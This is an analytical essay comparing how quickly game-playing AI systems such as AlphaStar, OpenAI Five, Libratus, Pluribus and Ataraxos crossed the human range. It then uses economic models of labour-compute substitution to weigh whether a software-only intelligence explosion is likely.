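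Korzekwa (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that the crossing took about 21 years. He counts from 1998, when the first StarCraft game came out, because conversations with bot programmers suggested that a bot could have beaten a new player from the beginning. His end date is December 2018, when AlphaStar beat MaNa 5–0 at StarCraft II, which is a different game. MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings, so if the endpoint were beating the best player in the world, the crossing would have no end date.

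In Dota 2, the measured crossing time depends heavily on which markers are used. OpenAI wrote a scripted bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs. If someone could have written such a bot when the game came out in 2013, Korzekwa's approach would count from that year. The table compares that date with two later starting points, using match dates from OpenAI and from Berner and colleagues.

| Lower marker | Time to first series win over a professional team (October 5, 2018) | Time to beating the world champions (April 13, 2019) |
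|---|---|---|
| A bot that beats beginners (possible from 2013) | about 5 years | about 6 years |
| Even with a team at the 46th percentile (May 15, 2018) | under 5 months | 11 months |
| Ahead of a team at the 99th percentile (June 2018) | 4 months | 10 months |

The same system therefore took between four months and six years to cross "the human range", depending on how that range is defined. It never crossed the range if the upper marker is a program that no human team can beat, or if the game has to include all 117 heroes.

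Outside games, estimates of when AI passed humans also depend on the choice of tasks. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* estimates that AI passed average humans on technical and scientific benchmarks in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. These dates depend on leaving out 8 of 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, the average human ranks above the domain expert, because average people mostly took common-sense tests that are hard for AI, while experts took science tests.

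### What changed between the systems

The table sets out the crossings with the clearest dates. Most of them cover only part of the human range.

| Game | Earlier point | Later point | Time | Change in training computation | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-up poker | Claudico loses to professionals, May 2015 | Libratus wins, January 2017 | 20 months | 5 to 7.5 times more core-hours | Safe search; new supercomputer |
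| Six-player poker | No test against weaker players | Pluribus wins, 2019 | Unknown | About 1,200 times fewer core-hours than Libratus | Depth-limited search; same two researchers |
| StarCraft II | DeepMind's agents make no significant progress, 2017 | AlphaStar reaches Grandmaster, 2019 | About 2 years | Unknown | Human games; league training |
| Dota 2, one against one | Beats a tester at the 15th percentile, June 2017 | Beats the top solo player, August 2017 | 2 months | Increased by an unpublished amount | New inputs; better algorithms |
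| Dota 2, teams | Even with a team at the 46th percentile, May 2018 | Beats OG, April 2019 | 11 months | 8 times more after August 2018 | Larger network; bug fixes; fuller rules |
| Stratego | DeepNash reaches expert level, 2022 | Ataraxos beats Niemeijer, 2025 | 3 years | About 500 times cheaper | New training method; search; 6 authors instead of 34 |
| Generals.io | Top 25, 2025 | First place, 2026 | About 1 year | Unknown | Much faster simulator; simpler training |

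Heads-up poker programs gained computing power and better methods at the same time. Claudico used 2 to 3 million core-hours and Libratus about 15 million. The true increase in computation was probably larger, because Libratus ran on a newer machine, Bridges. Feldman reports that Bridges was 33 times faster than the supercomputer it replaced and had eight and a half times the memory. Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, said his team was "pushing on the supercomputing like crazy".

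Two matches aren't enough to tell how much of the improvement came from the hardware and how much from search. But in the turn hold'em experiments, search helped far more than making the blueprint ten times larger, so search seems more likely to explain most of the improvement. The researchers also had more than enough hardware in 2015 to train a program like Pluribus, but they didn't yet have the method.

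Six-player poker has no known date for when AI reached the lower end of the human range, because Pluribus's published tests were against elite professionals. This is a common problem. The project behind *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to measure how long AI took to cross the human range in several areas, but changed direction partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

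OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives the most detailed record, which covers one-against-one Dota 2. On May 8, a tester at about the 15th percentile said he was improving faster than the bot. The bot beat him in early June, and by June 30 it was winning most games against a tester at the 58th percentile. On July 8 it barely got its first win against a semi-professional at the 99.99th percentile, and on August 10 it beat Sumail, the top one-against-one player, 6–0.

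OpenAI credits this progress to new features, better algorithms and larger scale, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Some of the final gains came from small fixes. On Monday, August 7, the professional player Pajkatt won a game by buying an item unusually early, so OpenAI added that purchase to the bot's training. Another professional, Sumail, won two of three games against Wednesday's version but lost every game to Thursday's. Players at a public event still found several ways to beat the bot, such as leading a crowd of computer-controlled units around the map until the bot's tower fell.

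The five-player system went from the 46th percentile to the 99th in about three weeks, then took ten months to beat the champions. Part of those ten months went into learning a harder version of the game, because the rules of the early matches made both teams play the same heroes and left out important parts of professional play.

After the system lost at The International in August 2018, OpenAI said it needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of its remaining scripts. Its next matches suggest that reaching professional level took much less than the eightfold increase in training that OpenAI later credited for the win over OG. On October 5, six weeks after the defeats, the system beat the professional Team Lithium 3–0, using the same preset line-ups as at The International in two of the games. If OpenAI spread its computation evenly over the months after the defeats, the system had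 used a little over twice its August total by October 5. This is only a rough estimate, because Lithium may have been weaker than the teams at The International.

Stratego is the clearest case of a better method determining when AI crossed the human range. Sokota and colleagues' Ataraxos cost far less to train than DeepMind's DeepNash. The hardware DeepMind had in 2022 could have trained Ataraxos many times over, but the training method it built on didn't appear until 2023. Its fast simulator also helped, though the team could have used a slower one by spending more money.

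### Three lengths of time

Discussions of fast AI progress often conflate the length of one training run, the time between a weaker system and a stronger one, and the time from the first serious effort to victory.

| Game | One training run | Between systems | From first serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-up poker | about 2 months (Libratus) | 20 months | about 14 years |
| StarCraft II | 44 days (AlphaStar's league) | about 2 years | 21 years, counting from the first StarCraft |
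| Dota 2, teams | about 39 days (Rerun, to the level that beat OG) | 11 months | 28 months |
| Stratego | 1 week (Ataraxos's self-play) | 3 years | unknown |
| Generals.io | 7 days | about 1 year | about 8 years |

Once the design is fixed, computing power largely determines how long training takes. The Generals.io agent trained for about a week on four GPUs and would have needed about four weeks on one. However, adding machines has diminishing returns, as OpenAI found in its batch-size experiments.

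Teams also choose how long their runs will take. Few would start a run that needed ten years, and a team whose program could learn in an hour would probably make it larger or give it a harder task. This is probably why every run in the table lasted between a week and about two months, even though costs ranged from about $2,000 to millions of dollars. The time a program takes to go from random play to superhuman level, even if only a week, is therefore poor evidence of how long the field needed to learn how to train it.

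New methods can determine the time between systems, as they did in Stratego, but Dota 2 is a more complicated case. PPO was already available in 2017, so OpenAI didn't have to wait for a new learning algorithm. It needed more training, but it also needed to learn how to run and design the system. (The distinction between one run and several systems is also blurred here, because OpenAI kept training the same network from June 2018.)

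A lot of that work was ordinary engineering, which counts as neither computing power nor algorithms. At first, Dota 2 would start on a cloud GPU only if the machine detected a monitor, so OpenAI configured its servers to simulate one. The version that beat amateur teams in 2018 still had serious bugs, including one that gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), the OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor estimated that the machine learning science in the one-against-one project took perhaps a few person-weeks.

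The third period depends heavily on when people start trying. OpenAI began work on Dota 2 in late December 2016, after deep reinforcement learning had beaten a Go champion, and beat the Dota champions 28 months later. An equally good team starting in 2013 would probably have taken longer, because deep reinforcement learning was just beginning to work on simple Atari games. StarCraft's 21 years include a long period when most bots were hobby projects, followed by a short one when DeepMind spent millions of dollars. A sudden increase in investment can make a crossing look fast even if neither hardware nor algorithms are improving unusually quickly.

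### Why these games may mislead

These games are not a random sample. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Y Combinator that the team went down a list of the most popular games on Twitch, a video-streaming site. League of Legends came first, but it didn't run on Linux and had no interface for programs. Dota 2 was the first on the list that met both requirements. The team had already begun work when it settled on the one-against-one version in the spring or early summer of 2017.

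Researchers chose games that were hard to play well but practical to run on thousands of machines. OpenAI said it wanted a problem beyond the reach of existing methods, and AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* says researchers chose StarCraft II mainly because it was popular and difficult for AI. Many activities outside games are both hard to do well and hard to simulate at that scale, so progress in them could be much slower.

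Recorded crossings may also be faster than average because only successful projects produce a date. Suppose a good team could master five games in one year each and five others in 20 years each. If labs abandoned any project that hadn't succeeded after three years, every recorded crossing would have taken one year, although the average for all ten games would be 10.5 years.

The times are harder to compare because some projects took more effort than others. The one-against-one Dota project grew from two people to about ten, and the final Dota paper has 25 authors, while the Generals.io paper has three. Researcher-years would be a fairer unit than calendar years, but the developers don't report them, and author lists don't show how much time each person spent.

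Failed ideas are also mostly missing from the record. In August 2017, OpenAI proposed starting on five-on-five Dota 2 by imitating people, and had collected 5.8 million expert games to do so. Ten months later, it announced a system that learned entirely from self-play, without explaining whether imitation had failed or become unnecessary. For Generals.io, an early attempt appeared in a 2018 paper that its authors withdrew from a conference. Starting the count with the 2025 agent instead makes the effort appear to have taken one year rather than eight.

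Stratego and poker show that a new method can let AI beat the best humans without more computing power. But they are selected successes, and they don't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the games in which researchers looked for such a method and didn't find one. StarCraft II may be one of those games, since none of the later agents discussed here has matched AlphaStar across all three races, let alone beaten the best human players with each.

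## What the games imply about compute bottlenecks in AI research

DeepMind's 2022 hardware could have trained Ataraxos many times over, so superhuman Stratego required a new method rather than more chips. If the rest of AI research works the same way, progress could speed up a great deal without new hardware. The extreme case is a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of computers.

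Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year. They also estimate that once AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could do the work of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

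The main objection is that researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and training takes computing power, or compute. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments, so the extra researchers might achieve very little.

Poker and Stratego suggest a reply to this objection:

1. New ideas cut the cost of superhuman play by factors of hundreds or more.
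2. Finding those ideas took little compute.
3. Research on the most advanced AI models resembles research on games.
4. So a large supply of AI researchers could speed up AI progress on fixed hardware.

The conclusion depends on how far extra research effort can make up for a lack of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution.

### How far effort can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L, human or artificial, into one measure of effective research:

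F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The higher σ is, the more easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights, σ = 0.5 and K fixed at 1, the formula simplifies to

F = 2L/(1 + L)

The table shows output relative to today's, with compute fixed and labour and compute weighted equally. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.5, increasing labour from one unit to ten raises output from 1 to 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. Output has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but not when σ is 1 or higher.

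| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight on compute. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1/γ, so it would be 10 if that weight were only 0.1.

Even without a ceiling, progress can slow down because ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu describe the growth of algorithm quality A as

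dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ

where θ is a constant, φ measures how past progress affects new discoveries, and λ measures how much extra research helps. Once AI does the research, labour grows with A. Explosive growth then requires:

- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1
- φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 if σ is exactly 1
- φ > 1 if σ is below 1

Suppose φ is 0, λ is 1.4 and the weights are equal. If σ is above 1, the relevant sum is 1.4 and progress explodes. If σ is exactly 1, the sum is 0.7, so the growth rate falls over time even though output has no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible because it would allow an explosion with a constant number of human researchers. A ceiling would rule out endless acceleration, but a temporary 32-fold speed-up would still be enormous.

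### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had no measure of research output, so they looked at how the companies' mix of inputs changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace one input with the other should buy much more of whichever gets relatively cheaper. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that halving the relative price of compute led companies to use about six times as much of it per employee. By this estimate, compute puts no ceiling on research.

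The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, yet the companies still shifted their spending towards compute. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

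Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks gave similar results, but changing how they priced compute lowered the first estimate to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Falling below the threshold matters less than it seems, because with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 is over 300 times today's output.

The lack of data on research compute is a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments each company could run constant in their data, so they used the second model to estimate the effect of an input that never changes. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

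Even the 2024 figure is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The paper suggests that companies could measure directly how well labour and compute substitute for each other by giving teams random amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

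### What it cost to find past ideas

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 ideas used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open language models, and estimated how much computation the experiments in each idea's original paper used. Researchers could have developed about half of the ideas with no more computation than training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these took many chips to test.

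One of the 36 was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The experiments in the paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI Five used.

These figures support the view that important ideas can be found with little compute, but they leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. Among ideas that needed significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. This growth could mean that new ideas need larger experiments, or only that researchers used the extra chips they had.

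Counting ideas also treats them as equally valuable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older type of network that OpenAI Five used, grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. At 2017 levels of compute, the researchers estimated the transformer's gain at about 77-fold. The benefit of improving the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the network during training, seemed to be the same at every scale.

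Ideas like the transformer are a problem for the software-only argument. Small experiments can undervalue them, although in this case they would still have picked the better network. And a company that can't enlarge its training runs would miss much of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing.

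They also give a reason why this may be too pessimistic. Researchers may have found ideas that suit large training runs because the runs kept getting larger, and on fixed hardware they would look for other ideas. Ataraxos's designers did something similar when they chose a network that suited their small budget.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in staff or compute. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

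return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks, and estimate the effect of algorithmic efficiency on it at 6.5. The gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

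Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points, and sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. The researchers think the engineers very likely overestimated. Even if the engineers' figure is right, the feedback loop has only about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself (0.09 × 6.5). The effect has been growing, though, and a self-sustaining acceleration soon is still possible under the researchers' model.

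This calculation can't show whether compute would become a bottleneck. Its figure for the return to research comes from years when companies' staff and compute grew together, so we can't infer from it what the same researchers would have achieved without new chips.

The estimates that Chan and colleagues cite have the same weakness. They are estimates of the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate after full automation if compute isn't a constraint. The central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, and the data come from a period of rapid growth in compute, which probably biases the estimates upwards. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute "mixed". *Efficiency vs Capability in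 the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but by design it leaves out limits on experimental compute.

More AI labour may also add less than these models assume. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence.

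### Epoch AI's sceptics and Forethought's reply

One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that the same value in AI research would end a software-only explosion "after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency", but acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, quotes this argument and calculates that, with that value, progress could never exceed about six times its present speed.

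Davidson thinks that limit is implausibly low, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the training process. He also points out that the manufacturing estimates come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so they provide little evidence about a thousandfold increase or about workers who become smarter and faster. However, his view of the maximum speed is based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements.

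Davidson also replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and those won't need less compute if the models keep growing. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world had enough compute to run fell over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is a good reason to doubt that σ is close to zero. But total compute kept growing over the same decade, so we still can't tell what would happen if it stopped growing.

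Davidson's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would mainly limit the later stages of a software explosion. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that algorithms alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a lower threshold in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They think there is about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years.

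### Testing the argument on the games

Poker and Stratego show that new ideas can greatly reduce the compute needed, but the pace in Stratego was not extraordinary. Playing fewer games and using less compute per training round reduced the total about 75-fold in three years, or roughly fourfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use one estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level falls threefold a year. The drop was faster between Libratus and Pluribus, but poker and Stratego are both successes that people chose to study after the fact.

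The ideas behind the savings seem to have needed little compute to test. Four of Ataraxos's designers had taken part in the comparison of learning methods on small games, where each run lasted 10 million steps. The main Ataraxos run lasted 208 billion steps, about 20,000 times as many. The 7,000 or so small-game runs together took about a third as many steps as the main run, and the games were much simpler. In poker, Brown and colleagues tested depth-limited search, the main improvement behind Pluribus, on a program that took 700 core-hours to train.

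Researchers couldn't learn everything from small games, though. Sokota and colleagues still can't fully explain why filtering the moves helped Ataraxos, so they probably couldn't have predicted the benefit from theory alone. When they trained the program without distributing the work across GPUs, its rating rose along a similarly shaped curve but stayed much lower. A small run could therefore have shown that the method worked, but not how strong the final program would be.

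OpenAI Five is the best counterexample. Its developers learned how to design it during a training run that used about five times as much computation as its later repeat, Rerun. With only enough compute for Rerun, they wouldn't have known what to build. A short test also misled them about how many heroes the system could learn in time. But some of the original run's computation went to relearning the game after its rules changed, so they could have discovered the design with somewhat less.

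The ratio was similar for the Generals.io project, whose reported experiments used about five times as much GPU time as its final run. OpenAI's total compute in 2024 was about ten times what its final runs used, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. By this measure, research on games and on language models is not very different. But the Generals.io experiments would have cost only about $10,000 in total, so the project's developers could probably have paid for more. A company that already uses nearly all its chips can't add an experiment without giving up another. We can therefore learn little from research on cheap games about what happens when compute is scarce.

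### Where the analogy breaks down

Games have fast simulators and clear results, so a researcher can train two versions of a Stratego program, play them against each other thousands of times and see which wins more often. Some AI research is like this. Making a model run faster, for example, has an obvious measure of success. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with such work and less with designing new kinds of network, where ideas take more resources to test. It is also harder to tell whether a change has improved a model's judgement or its ability to learn in unfamiliar situations. The largest training runs can take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers are available.

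Games also differ from AI research in that a game stays the same size. When someone finds a better way to learn Stratego, the final training run and the experiments both need less compute. An AI company may instead use the freed compute to train a more capable model, and its experiments may then have to grow as well. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, 2.58 and about zero, differ because they make different assumptions about whether experiments have to grow. We can't use games to choose between the estimates, because experiments on a game of fixed size don't have to grow.

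The games also lack the feedback loop in which AI systems help design better ones. People designed all these programs, and nobody used Pluribus to help design Ataraxos. Their history can show that good ideas save compute, but not that a million AIs doing research would find such ideas a thousand times as fast as a thousand people.

### How far the games should change a reader's view

The games should make a software-only explosion seem slightly more likely. They show that large gains in efficiency don't always require large experiments, and that researchers with plenty of hardware can overlook such gains for years. But games avoid most of the conditions that would create a compute bottleneck, so we would expect discoveries that take little compute to be almost as common in games even if compute did limit research on the most advanced models.

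Suppose a reader starts with a 25% chance of a software-only explosion, the middle of Davidson's range. Suppose also that the record in games is 1.25 times as likely in a world where such an explosion can happen as in one where it can't. The odds then rise from 1:3 to 1.25:3, or a probability of 29%. The ratio of 1.25 is a judgement, but even a ratio of 1.5 would raise the probability only to 33%.
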